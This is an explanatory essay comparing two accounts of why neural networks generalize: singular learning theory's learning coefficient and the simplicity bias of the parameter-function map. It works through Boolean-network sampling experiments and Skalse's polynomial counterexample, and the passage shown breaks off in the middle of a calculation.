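# Singularities or the volume of simple functions: two explanations of why neural networks generalize

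## The two explanations and the formula that separates them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Engineers train it on examples with known answers (the training data) by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. They usually do this with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss downhill on small batches of the data. A network generalizes when it also does well on new examples from the same source.

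Many neural networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data. Such a network can fit the same examples in a vast number of ways that give different outputs on other inputs. Training nevertheless tends to find a fit that works on new examples, and researchers have two explanations for this. One comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, and is based on the shape of the loss around the network's best parameters. The other is that randomly chosen weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, so a search that doesn't favor particular weights should find a simple function that fits the data.

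Both explanations concern volumes in the space of weights, so they are easy to confuse. One attributes generalization to the volume's overall size, and the other to the rate at which the volume shrinks as we require a better fit.

### The puzzle

The classical explanation of why learning works is that the learner chooses from a restricted class of functions. If the class has limited capacity (roughly, limited flexibility to fit arbitrary data) and the sample is large enough, training error is close to the error on new data for every function in the class simultaneously. The guarantee is stronger for simpler classes, which gives Occam's razor a precise meaning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews this theory and the experiment that undermined its use for deep learning.

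In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to all the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained standard networks on these images without changing any settings. The networks fit the random labels perfectly, and also fit every mixture of true and random labels that they tried. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling than with true labels, but training then converged quickly. Networks trained only on random labels can do no better than guess the classes of new images, while the same networks trained on the true labels classify new images well.

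Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the random labels show SGD is not confined to a small, well-behaved part of what a network can express, so the network's flexibility can't be dismissed as merely nominal. If the reachable class were small, training error would track the error on new data. Networks trained on random labels unavoidably fail on new images, so they would have failed on the training set too, but they did not. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the standard methods of restraining a network, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the networks still generalized, only slightly less well. An explanation of generalization therefore has to address which of the many available fits training selects.

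The usual proposal is that neural networks generalize because training selects a "simple" fit to the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of functions, and they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization. Description length is not an adequate measure of simplicity as it stands, because changing the encoding can make a short description long. These objections are a useful standard for judging the two explanations, both of which replace "simple" with a quantity that we can calculate, at least in small cases.

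### Counting functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) move the question from weights to functions. Their parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. A great many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the function.

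Engineers draw a network's starting weights at random from the initialization distribution. The function prior, P(f), is the probability that a network with weights drawn this way computes the function f. It is the share of weight space that f occupies, weighted by the initialization distribution. A network has a simplicity bias if P(f) is far larger for simple functions than for complex ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue from algorithmic information theory that P(f) should fall exponentially with the complexity of f, and they measured the bias in small networks. They call it the fundamental reason that deep networks generalize.

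Training data enter through Bayes' rule. Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, use an all-or-nothing likelihood: a function has likelihood 1 if it gets every example in the sample S right and 0 if it misses any. For the functions that fit, the posterior probability is

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S. Every other function gets zero. If two functions both fit, and one had a million times the other's prior probability, it still has a million times the other's probability afterwards. The data remove functions and leave the odds among the survivors alone.

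Guess-and-check, a very crude learning algorithm, samples from this posterior exactly. It draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training data. It is impractical for large networks, but it adds no bias of its own, so if it generalizes, the function prior is the reason. The volume hypothesis claims that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume, and that this explains most of the generalization people see.

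Valle Pérez and colleagues do have a theorem to offer, from a family of results called PAC-Bayes bounds. Let E be the average error on new data of functions drawn from the posterior above, after n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

−ln(1 − E) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1).

With 10,000 examples, two possible labels and δ = 0.05, the bound puts the average error below 9.6% even if the fitting functions occupy a share of only e^(−1000) of weight space. There are 2^10,000 ways to label the sample, and their prior probabilities add up to one, so a typical random labelling has a share of about 2^(−10,000) or less. The bound is then no better than 50%, the error rate of random guessing. The same formula therefore allows good generalization on real labels and none on random ones, and it does not depend on the number of parameters.

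This partly meets the demand of Sterkenburg and colleagues, but the theorem connects generalization to volume. Connecting it to simplicity requires a further premise, that real-world labels are of the kind to which random networks give a large P(S). Valle Pérez and colleagues accept this premise because they expect real problems to have structure. No study of networks alone could prove that expectation, because it is about the world.

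### Counting near-solutions

Singular learning theory measures the volume of weights that are almost as good as the best. This volume, V(ε), is the prior probability of the weights whose loss is less than ε above the best achievable. The theory's explanation of generalization depends on how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero.

In a regular model, different weights give different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around its single best point. The near-solutions then form a small ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε, so with d parameters V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). A singular model doesn't meet these conditions, either because different weights can compute the same function or because the loss is flat to second order in some direction at its minimum. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that feedforward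 networks with ReLU units, a standard type, are singular. This is because when a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

Watanabe's theory covers both kinds of model. For a smooth enough loss (the technical requirement is that it be analytic) and a prior that is positive everywhere, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

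The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) in algebraic geometry. The integer m is the multiplicity, and the factor c is the volume constant, which reflects the coarse size of the region. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1. In a singular model that can represent the truth exactly, λ is at most d/2 and often well below it. The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a solution is λ calculated only in the neighbourhood of that solution.

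An example with two weights is enough to show the difference. Suppose the weights are uniformly distributed on the square [−1,1]², and consider first the loss w1² + w2². The weights with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, which has area πε out of a total of 4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008% of the square. Here λ = 1, m = 1 and c = π/4.

The loss w1²w2², which Levine (2026) also uses in *Math for AI Safety*, is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect solutions form a cross and the near-solutions a thickened cross. The thickened cross takes up √ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε) of the square. At ε = 0.0001 this is 0.01 × 5.6, or about 5.6%, which is about 700 times the disc's share, although both models have the same number of weights. The learning coefficient is 1/2, and the logarithm appears because the multiplicity is 2. The ratio between the two shares grows as ε shrinks.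 At ε = 0.00000001 the cross still has 0.1% of the square, about 130,000 times as much as the disc.

Multiplying the loss w1² + w2² by 100 makes the bowl steeper and shrinks the disc's area by 99% at every tolerance, so c drops by a factor of 100 while λ stays at 1. Murfet and colleagues show more generally that when the loss near a solution is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares, and the steepness in each direction affects only c. A ten-parameter model whose loss uses eight squares therefore has λ = 4, while a regular model with ten parameters would have λ = 5.

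From V(ε) it is a short step to Bayesian learning. Given n examples, a Bayesian multiplies the prior density at each setting of the weights by its likelihood, which is e^(−nL) if L is the average loss there. Adding this up over a region gives the region's total posterior weight (before one rescales all the regions to sum to one), and minus the logarithm of that total is the region's free energy. Lower free energy means more posterior weight. Watanabe's expansion of it is

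F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

with L now the loss at the best weights in the region.

The expansion follows roughly from the volume formula. Excess loss K multiplies the posterior density of a setting of the weights by e^(−nK). This factor is about a third at K = 1/n and about one in 22,000 at K = 10/n, so the settings that matter are those whose loss is within roughly 1/n of the lowest. The region's posterior weight is therefore about e^(−nL) × V(1/n). Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume formula and taking minus the logarithm gives the λ log n and log log n terms, plus −log c, which does not grow with n and so is part of the bounded term. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same 1/n through coding theory, on the grounds that n data points cannot justify specifying the weights any more finely.

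The same coefficient also determines the prediction error. A Bayesian predicts by averaging over the whole posterior, and the expected Bayes generalization error of this average is λ/n to leading order. Error here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. We can see this from the expansion, because one more example increases the free energy on average by the expected loss on that example, and λ log n grows by about λ/n at each step.

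This improves on the older theory, whose complexity penalty of (d/2) log n seemed to imply that any network with millions of weights would generalize poorly. Murfet and colleagues point out that this penalty comes from a calculation that is valid only for regular models. However, the λ/n formula holds for the posterior average, whereas SGD produces something much closer to a single best-fitting set of weights. For such a set, they give an error of C/n, where the constant C is generally larger than λ in singular models.

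### Where the explanations part

Suppose two regions of weight space, A and B, both contain perfect fits to the data. The volume function is V(ε) = 10⁻⁶ ε near the solutions in A and V(ε) = ε² near those in B. Region A has the lower learning coefficient (1 versus 2), so its solutions are simpler by the standard of singular learning theory. But its constant c is a million times smaller. Setting ε = 1/n gives the weight of each region after n examples.

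| Examples, n | Weight of A | Weight of B | Larger region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | B, by a factor of 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | B, by a factor of 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | neither |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ | A, by a factor of 100 |

The posterior is mostly in B below about a million examples and mostly in A above that. (The exact integral includes a factor that the 1/n rule ignores, which moves the crossing to two million.) Someone who knew only the learning coefficients would always predict A, which would be wrong with 60,000 examples.

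Each halving of ε shrinks region A's volume by one bit (a factor of two) and region B's by two. Region A starts about 20 bits smaller, because a million is about 2^20, and it gains back one bit on region B at each halving, so the two volumes are equal after about 20 halvings. Daniel Murfet reads the learning coefficient in a similar way in the comments under Skalse (2023), *my criticism of singular learning theory*. On his reading, λ measures how many further bits one needs to pin down a better solution when one already has a fairly good one. He calls this a "microscopic" matter. He notes that a region's coarse volume contributes only to the constant term, and he rejects the reading that singular learning theory merely favours whatever fills a lot of space.

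About the mathematics he is right, and Joar Skalse accepts the theorems. What they leave open is how much data counts as a lot. For two regions that fit equally well and have the same multiplicity, the crossing comes where

log n = log(c_B / c_A) / (λ_B − λ_A).

A million-fold advantage in coarse volume lasts for a million examples if the learning coefficients differ by 1, but disappears almost immediately if they differ by 100. Large networks can plausibly have large gaps in both quantities, so we can't tell which matters in practice from the formula alone, without knowing the sizes of the gaps.

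Supporters of singular learning theory explain generalization by λ. Supporters of the function prior explain it by coarse volume at the amounts of data people actually use. Their volume is an extreme case of the same formula. If the loss is the fraction of wrong answers over a finite set of inputs, the weights that compute the target function f exactly fill a positive volume, P(f), and V(ε) stops shrinking once it reaches P(f). The exponent is then zero and the constant is P(f).

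Even advocates of λ do not dismiss the constant term. Murfet told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the term was "not insignificant" in a small network his group had studied, at the sample sizes they used, and that it could favour some regions over others across a considerable range of n. Vaintrob is more worried in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory). He grants that the theory is exact for large enough n, but warns that its errors at finite n may be enormous in a model with very many parameters. Jesse Hoogland is more optimistic in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, remarking that a few trillion words of training text are much closer to infinity than to zero. That argument may hold for language models, but it is harder to make for an image classifier trained on tens of thousands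 of examples.

### Who holds which view

Watanabe developed the mathematics of the singular account. Murfet and Susan Wei, working in Melbourne, applied it to deep learning, and Hoogland and Liam Carroll wrote the introductions from which many AI safety researchers learned about it. The case for the function prior comes mainly from Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Ard Louis, Chris Mingard and Skalse. Skalse has also devised a polynomial model as a counterexample to the singular account.

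The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers and posts suggest. In his exchange with Skalse, Murfet splits the puzzle into two questions. The first is how an overparameterized model can generalize at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering it, given the large-n limit and some technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people care about. Murfet concedes that the existing results are "far from resolving" this question, though they reduce it to the question of why networks on natural data should have a low λ. Skalse does not find the first question very mysterious, because a Bayesian can give some prior probability to every computable model and still learn. He wants an answer to the second, and he expects to find it in the parameter-function map.

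### Training as sampling

Both explanations treat training as roughly Bayesian sampling rather than modelling SGD itself, and they apply to trained networks only if that premise holds. Valle Pérez and colleagues say explicitly that their error bound applies if the training algorithm samples close to uniformly from the weights with zero training error. Watanabe's theorems concern the posterior, and Levine lists as a central open problem whether the same geometry predicts what gradient descent selects.

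There is some reason to take the premise seriously. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) observe that SGD is noisy, and that with the right kind of noise it would become a known method for drawing samples from a posterior. The chance of ending in a given minimum would then be proportional to that minimum's total posterior weight, as the comparison of A and B assumes. This is a strong condition, because the noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and stay the same throughout training. Mingard and colleagues tested the premise directly on image classifiers.

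Hoogland says his biggest doubt about the singular account is the link between Bayesian inference and SGD. Murfet told Filan that he does not expect this link to be worked out soon. He finds the analogy most credible when two solutions lie close together and the next step of training could lead toward either. When they lie far apart in weight space, the outcome depends on the whole path of training, and it is much less clear that comparing their posterior probabilities predicts which one SGD will reach.

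## Random networks computing Boolean functions

A Boolean function takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so we can write a function of seven inputs as a string of 128 bits, one output for each combination. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10^38. A network that can compute nearly all of these functions could fit its training data and still generalize badly. Yet the system is small enough to estimate the function prior P(f) by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appears, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did in 2018.

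### What random weights compute

Their network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a single output that they converted to 0 or 1. It had 2,001 weights, including the constant added at each unit. They checked that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions. Then they drew complete sets of weights at random, ten billion for one initialization distribution and ten million for each of several others, and counted how often each function appeared.

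If all the functions were equally likely, hardly any would turn up twice. Ten billion draws would have less than one chance in a billion billion of containing a single repeat. In fact some functions turned up constantly. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the function of rank r had a probability close to

P = 1 / (88.7 r),

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. This is Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in ordinary text. It gives the commonest function about 1.1% of weight space and the rarest about 3 × 10^(−41), a spread of 39 orders of magnitude. Nobody has observed most of that spread. Ten billion samples can't reveal probabilities much below 10^(−10), so about thirty of the 39 orders depend on the law continuing to hold. It has no adjustable parameters, so the good fit at the top is some reason to believe it, but this is a very long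 extrapolation.

They measured complexity with Lempel–Ziv (LZ) complexity, a method from file compression. It cuts the string from left to right into "words", ending each word as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string, so a repetitive string has few words. The LZ complexity is the number of words, averaged over the forward and backward readings, times log2 of the string's length (here log2 128 = 7). The two constant functions have the minimum complexity of 7.

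Every high-probability function had low LZ complexity. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights, or changing their variance, made very little difference to the ranking curve.

### The coding-theorem bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this pattern because of a result in algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly one can describe things. They used it in the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

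where K(f) is a measure of the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the parameter-function map but not on f.

The argument starts from the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints f. Suppose a program contains a description of the network and its initialization distribution. Because computers store weights to finite precision, the program can in principle try every setting of the weights and compute P(f) for every function. It can then build an efficient code that gives more probable functions shorter codewords. The codeword for f is about log2(1/P(f)) bits long, so a function with probability 1/8 gets a codeword of three bits.

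Anyone who has this program needs only the codeword to print f. The program and the codeword together are therefore a description of f, and the shortest description can't be longer. This gives

K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + K(map) + a constant,

where K(map) is the length of the description of the network and its initialization. Rearranging, P(f) is at most 2^(−K(f) + K(map) + constant). A function that needs a long description can't fill much of weight space, because otherwise its codeword would provide a short one.

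No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, because that would require determining which shorter programs eventually finish, and no general method can do this. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore use LZ complexity instead. The constant a adjusts for the change of units, and b accounts for the length of the map's description.

With seven inputs, the strict form of the theorem gives almost no information. A program can print any 128-bit string by quoting it, so K(f) is never much more than 128 bits, or sixteen characters of text. A program that builds a network and ranks its functions is almost certainly longer than that. If so, K(map) is larger than K(f) for every function, and the upper bound on P(f) is above 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues list a short description of the map as a condition for the bound. They argue that larger systems meet this condition, because the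 map's description grows slowly while the output string doubles in length with each extra input. For the seven-input network, the theorem suggested looking for a simplicity bias, but the evidence for one comes from the sampling.

### What an upper bound can't explain

Even where the theorem applies, it gives only an upper bound on a function's volume. Complex functions can't have much volume, but a simple function may have a great deal, very little or none. The argument shows that any bias in a map must be toward simple functions, but, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that the map is biased.

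A lookup table satisfies the upper bound but gives simple functions probabilities far below it. The table has 128 weights, one for each combination of inputs, and returns 1 where the weight is positive and 0 otherwise. This map from weights to functions is easier to describe than any neural network. It can express every function, and if the weights are independent and symmetric about zero, each function has a probability of exactly 2^(−128). Even if we draw random tables until one fits the training data, its outputs on new inputs are still random guesses.

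Less artificial models have a milder form of the same fault. In an appendix, Valle Pérez and colleagues discuss the Gaussian kernel, a standard tool that makes predictions agree for nearby inputs and lets them differ for distant ones. If the inputs have d dimensions, with room for ten separate neighbourhoods along each, there are 10^d neighbourhoods to label independently, so 2^(10^d) functions share most of the probability about equally. That is 1,024 functions in one dimension and 2^1000 in three. The map is simple and favours smooth functions, but in high dimensions its bias is far too weak to help.

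A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* objected that any simple map that gives functions unequal probabilities must be biased against complex ones. This includes polynomial fits, which often generalize badly, so the upper bound can't explain why networks do better than polynomials. According to the commenter, a theory needs to explain why networks have so few blind spots, meaning useful simple functions that get hardly any volume. Networks do have some, such as functions computed by a short program that repeats one operation many times in a loop. A feedforward network can't easily imitate such a program because its number of layers is fixed.

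Valle Pérez and colleagues mention, as a partial reply, that the functions found by random sampling typically lie close to the ceiling. This is true, but it doesn't help much with simple functions that have very little volume. These almost never turn up in a random sample, so the sample can't be used to count them.

A real explanation has to use facts about particular maps. One such result, for the simplest network, has a short proof. A perceptron has no hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and returns 1 if the total is positive. Suppose it has n inputs and no constant term, and each weight is positive or negative with equal chance, independently of the others. Then t, the number of input combinations for which it returns 1, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2^n − 1.

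To see why, suppose the sizes of the weights are fixed and only their signs vary. When all the weights are positive, the perceptron's totals are the sums of all the subsets of the sizes. For two weights of sizes 1 and 3, the totals are 0, 1, 3 and 4. Making some of the weights negative shifts the list down by the sum of their sizes. If the weight of size 1 becomes negative, the totals become −1, 0, 2 and 3, so the perceptron returns 1 for two combinations. Each choice of signs shifts the list by a different number from the original list. Here the shifts are 0, 1, 3 and 4, which leave three, two, one and no positive totals. The same argument works for any number of weights, ignoring exact ties, which have probability zero.

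With seven inputs, each value of t therefore has a probability of 1/128. Only one function has t = 0, the function that always returns 0, so it fills 1/128 of weight space on its own. The many functions with t = 64 together fill the same share. Chris Mingard and others published this result in 2019 in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. Entropy here measures how evenly a function's outputs divide between 0 and 1, and it is lowest when they are all the same. Unlike the coding theorem, this result guarantees that a simple function has a large volume, but only for a network that cannot express most Boolean functions, and only for a very crude kind of simplicity.

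### Which kind of simplicity?

Entropy doesn't fully explain the bias of larger networks toward simple functions. The string 010101… has the highest possible entropy but follows an obvious pattern. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on target functions that all had equal numbers of zeros and ones, and therefore the same entropy. The network's error on the full set of inputs still varied considerably, and it tended to be higher for targets with higher LZ complexity.

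They also compared P(f) with the length of the shortest expression for f in a standard logical form, and with two measures of how often flipping one or two input bits changes the output. One of these, the critical sample ratio, is the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different output. P(f) fell as complexity rose on every measure. In a larger test, they drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The estimated probability of a labelling again fell as its critical sample ratio rose.

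The measures agree on average but differ sharply on some functions, such as parity, which returns 1 when an odd number of its seven inputs are 1. A short loop can compute parity, and so can a circuit of six "exclusive or" gates. But flipping any single input changes the answer, which gives parity the highest possible critical sample ratio. In the standard logical form it needs 64 clauses, each containing all seven inputs. A bias towards small circuits would make parity fairly common among random networks, while a bias towards insensitive functions would make it extremely rare.

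Skalse considers it an open question which complexity measure to use, and he expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small Boolean circuits, or something close to that. The sampling experiments don't confirm this, because most of the functions sampled are simple on every measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that networks could learn some functions with the maximum LZ complexity, which suggests that the networks pick up regularities that LZ compression doesn't detect.

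The targets in that test were functions the same network computed with randomly drawn weights, so the network was already likely to compute them. On truly random targets, the network did no better than guessing and sometimes did worse.

### From bias to generalization

We can calculate how much it helps a learner when the target function fills a large share of weight space. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe an argument from two 2024 papers, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues. Suppose a random network has a one-in-a-million chance of computing the target function. The target always fits the training data, so guess-and-check needs at most a million guesses on average.

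A bad function, meaning one that is wrong on at least 20% of inputs, gets 100 random training examples right with a probability of at most 0.8^100, or about 2 × 10^(−10). The guesses don't depend on the data, so among a million of them we expect at most 0.0002 bad functions that fit. Guess-and-check will therefore almost certainly stop at a good function. If the target's probability were 10^(−39), the search could run for so long that bad functions would fit first, and the argument would no longer show that the result is good.

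Like the PAC-Bayes bound, this argument ties good generalization to P(f) rather than to simplicity itself. Pakman and colleagues treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. They object that it is either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation, because which weights "generalize well" depends on the target.

However, the argument concerns guess-and-check, and in trained networks some other property could explain the correlation between bias and good results. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work, including that of Valle Pérez and colleagues, couldn't rule this out because nobody had been able to change the bias much. They were able to change it by replacing ReLU units with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. When the initial weights of a deep tanh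 network are large enough, the network enters a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs.

Their network had seven inputs and ten layers of width 40. They varied σ_w, the standard deviation that sets the typical size of the initial weights, from 1 to 8. They drew the weights at random 100 million times at each setting and found that the simplicity bias weakened as σ_w rose. For each target function, they then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors on them, and tested the networks on the other 64.

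On simple targets, networks that started with σ_w = 8 did much worse than those that started with σ_w = 1. Both did badly on very complex targets. The networks with σ_w = 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned more complex ones. A learner that picks at random among all 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

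The chaotic network did badly even though it still had a large simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 2^(−128), so even these functions had a probability of only about 3 × 10^(−14). The bias must be strong enough to offset the number of complex functions. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets the same total probability. The measured total was nearly flat across levels of complexity for σ_w = 1, but was concentrated on complex functions for σ_w = 8.

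The Zipf law from the earlier experiment points to the same balance. Under that law, the functions ranked between r and 2r together have about 1/128 of the total probability, whether r is ten or a billion. If complexity rises by about one bit each time the rank doubles, the probability distribution over complexity is flat.

A small departure from the balance has large effects. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), with α slightly below 1, the total probability of all functions with complexity K grows as 2^((1−α)K). Increasing K by 100 bits then multiplies this total by about a thousand if α = 0.9, and by about a million if α = 0.8.

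In the 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues claimed only that the bias was "strong enough" to counteract the growth in the number of functions. In the published version, they claimed that it does so exactly. The evidence supports the weaker claim better. The measured distribution is only nearly flat, and LZ complexity is a rough substitute for true description length, so the experiment can't establish an exact cancellation. They were also unable to make the bias much stronger than usual, so they couldn't test the effect of doing so. They expect that too strong a bias would also be harmful, because complex targets would become hard to find.

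Mingard and colleagues also tested whether the capacity to express complex functions hurts generalization. Using 100 combinations as the training set, they set a ceiling on complexity and discarded any trained network whose function exceeded it. The error of the learner that picks at random grew steadily as they raised the ceiling. For the networks with σ_w = 1, raising the ceiling above the target's complexity made little difference, because training almost never produced any of the huge number of bad functions these networks could express.

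One weakness of the tanh experiment is that σ_w changes where training starts as well as the function prior. Large initial weights might simply make training work badly. To check the role of the prior, Mingard and colleagues predicted which complexities the trained networks would find, without using anything about training. They multiplied the total prior probability at complexity K by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε gets all m training examples right. For ε they used the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity. The predictions matched the main features of the results for both values of σ_w and for several targets and sizes of training set. That makes a pure training failure an unlikely explanation, at least in this small system. (Whether SGD follows the posterior in larger networks is a separate question, which image classifiers test more directly.)

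A similar pattern appeared in networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Increasing σ_w or adding layers to tanh networks made generalization worse. On the digits, a larger σ_w also shifted the prior towards labellings with a higher critical sample ratio. The full Bayesian calculation is infeasible for systems this large, so the evidence is only that the bias towards simple functions and the performance decline together.

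The simplicity bias therefore depends on the design of the network. With ReLU units it barely changes with σ_w, while with tanh units it can become too weak to be useful. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random ReLU networks favoured simpler functions when they had five or eight hidden layers instead of two. Extra layers instead push a tanh network with large weights further into chaos. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and colleagues, 2024), a study of untrained networks cited by Pakman and colleagues, found that most weight settings give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low but can be high, as in the chaotic tanh network.

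### The learning coefficient is the same for every function

A network's final step converts a real number to 1 if it lies above a threshold and to 0 if it lies below. This conversion determines what the learning coefficient λ can contribute. If none of the 128 numbers that a network produces lies exactly on the threshold, a small enough change to the weights leaves them all on the same side, because they vary continuously with the weights. All the weights in a small ball around the original ones therefore compute the same function, so the set of weights that compute it has positive volume.

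If the loss is the fraction of the 128 outputs that are wrong, it can't take any value between 0 and 1/128. Below that tolerance V(ε) stays at P(f), so every function has λ = 0 and c = P(f), the extreme case of the volume formula. (Watanabe's theorem requires a smooth loss and doesn't cover this case, but we don't need it, because we can read off the volume directly.)

Two functions that both fit the data then differ only in their constants, and no amount of data makes the smaller volume overtake the larger.

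This isn't evidence against singular learning theory, because the threshold removes any role for the learning coefficient λ. Nobody trains a network on the fraction of wrong answers, because it has no slope for training to follow. A fairer test uses a smooth loss, such as the squared difference between each output before the threshold and a target number. At an ordinary solution, where small changes to the weights can move all 128 outputs independently, this loss behaves like a sum of 128 squares, so λ is half of 128, or 64.

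At ordinary solutions λ is 64, far below half the number of weights, which is about 1,000, so λ shows that most of the network's parameters add nothing to its complexity. But λ has this value for every function, simple or complex, and the lookup table, which can't generalize at all, also has λ = 64. λ can differ between functions only at special solutions, where the outputs can't all move independently, for instance because some units have switched off.

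The trouble is partly that the system is so small. Watanabe's formula gives the error as λ/n when the number of examples n is large. With only 128 possible inputs, a large n means that the learner has seen every input many times and is only refining its estimates of noisy outputs, which the lookup table can do as well as any other learner. The Boolean experiments are more interesting after 64 examples, when half of the inputs are still unseen and the function prior determines what the learner predicts for them. No training set of photographs comes close to covering the possible images, so for photographs the large-n formula could in principle describe the error on inputs that the network has never seen.

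## A polynomial model built to favour complex solutions

In the Boolean networks, simple and complex functions had the same learning coefficient λ at ordinary solutions, so λ could not explain a preference for simple ones. Joar Skalse argues that λ can also favour complex solutions. In *my criticism of singular learning theory*, posted in November 2023, he describes a model in which, he says, the most complex solution has the lowest λ. He concludes that a low λ does not indicate simplicity unless the parameter-function map happens to link the two.

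His example contains a mistake, because all the solutions he compares have the same λ. But a small change to the model fixes this, and his logical point still holds.

### The model

The model has 15 weights, θ1 to θ15, and computes polynomials of degree four or less:

f(x) = θ1x⁴ + θ2θ3x³ + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15.

In an ordinary polynomial of this degree, each of the five coefficients is a single weight. In this model, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two weights, the coefficient of x² is a product of three, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. Different weights can give the same function (for example, doubling θ2 and halving θ3 leaves the function unchanged), so the model is singular. Its loss is also smooth, so Watanabe's theorems apply.

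Skalse supposes the training data are a single point, f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. The constant function is intuitively the best guess, but Skalse says x⁴ has the lowest λ, because the weights can move in more directions there without changing the function. For x⁴, the constant term has to be zero, and if θ11 is zero, the other four weights in that term can take any value. For f(x) = 1, the same five weights have to multiply to one, which seems to leave them less freedom.

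He then imagines a polynomial of the same kind with 500,000 parameters, fitted to 50,000 data points. He expects it to generalize badly, whereas a neural network with 500,000 parameters generalizes well from 50,000 images of handwritten digits. A commenter replied that this underestimates polynomials, because in many regression tasks, adding higher-degree terms keeps improving the predictions even after the fit is perfect.

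### Calculating λ and m

To check Skalse's claim, we can take each of the five functions in turn as the truth and calculate V(ε). The single data point is not enough for this. With only that point, the loss is (f(1) − 1)², which is zero for all five functions, and λ is 1/2 at every solution. Suppose instead that the loss is squared error and that the inputs are varied enough to determine all five coefficients. The loss then equals the sum of the five squared coefficient errors up to constant factors, which affect only the volume constant c. (Skalse specifies the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is proportional to squared error if the noise is Gaussian.)

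The calculation needs two standard rules, and both follow from the definition of V(ε). The product rule covers coefficients that have to be zero. If k weights are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the probability that the square of their product is below ε is exactly

√ε × (1 + t + t²/2! + … + t^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where t = ½ log(1/ε).

This holds because minus the logarithm of each weight's size has an exponential distribution, so the sum over k weights has a gamma distribution. Therefore λ is 1/2 for any k, and the multiplicity m is k. With k = 2, the formula gives the area of the thickened cross around the solutions of w1²w2² = 0.

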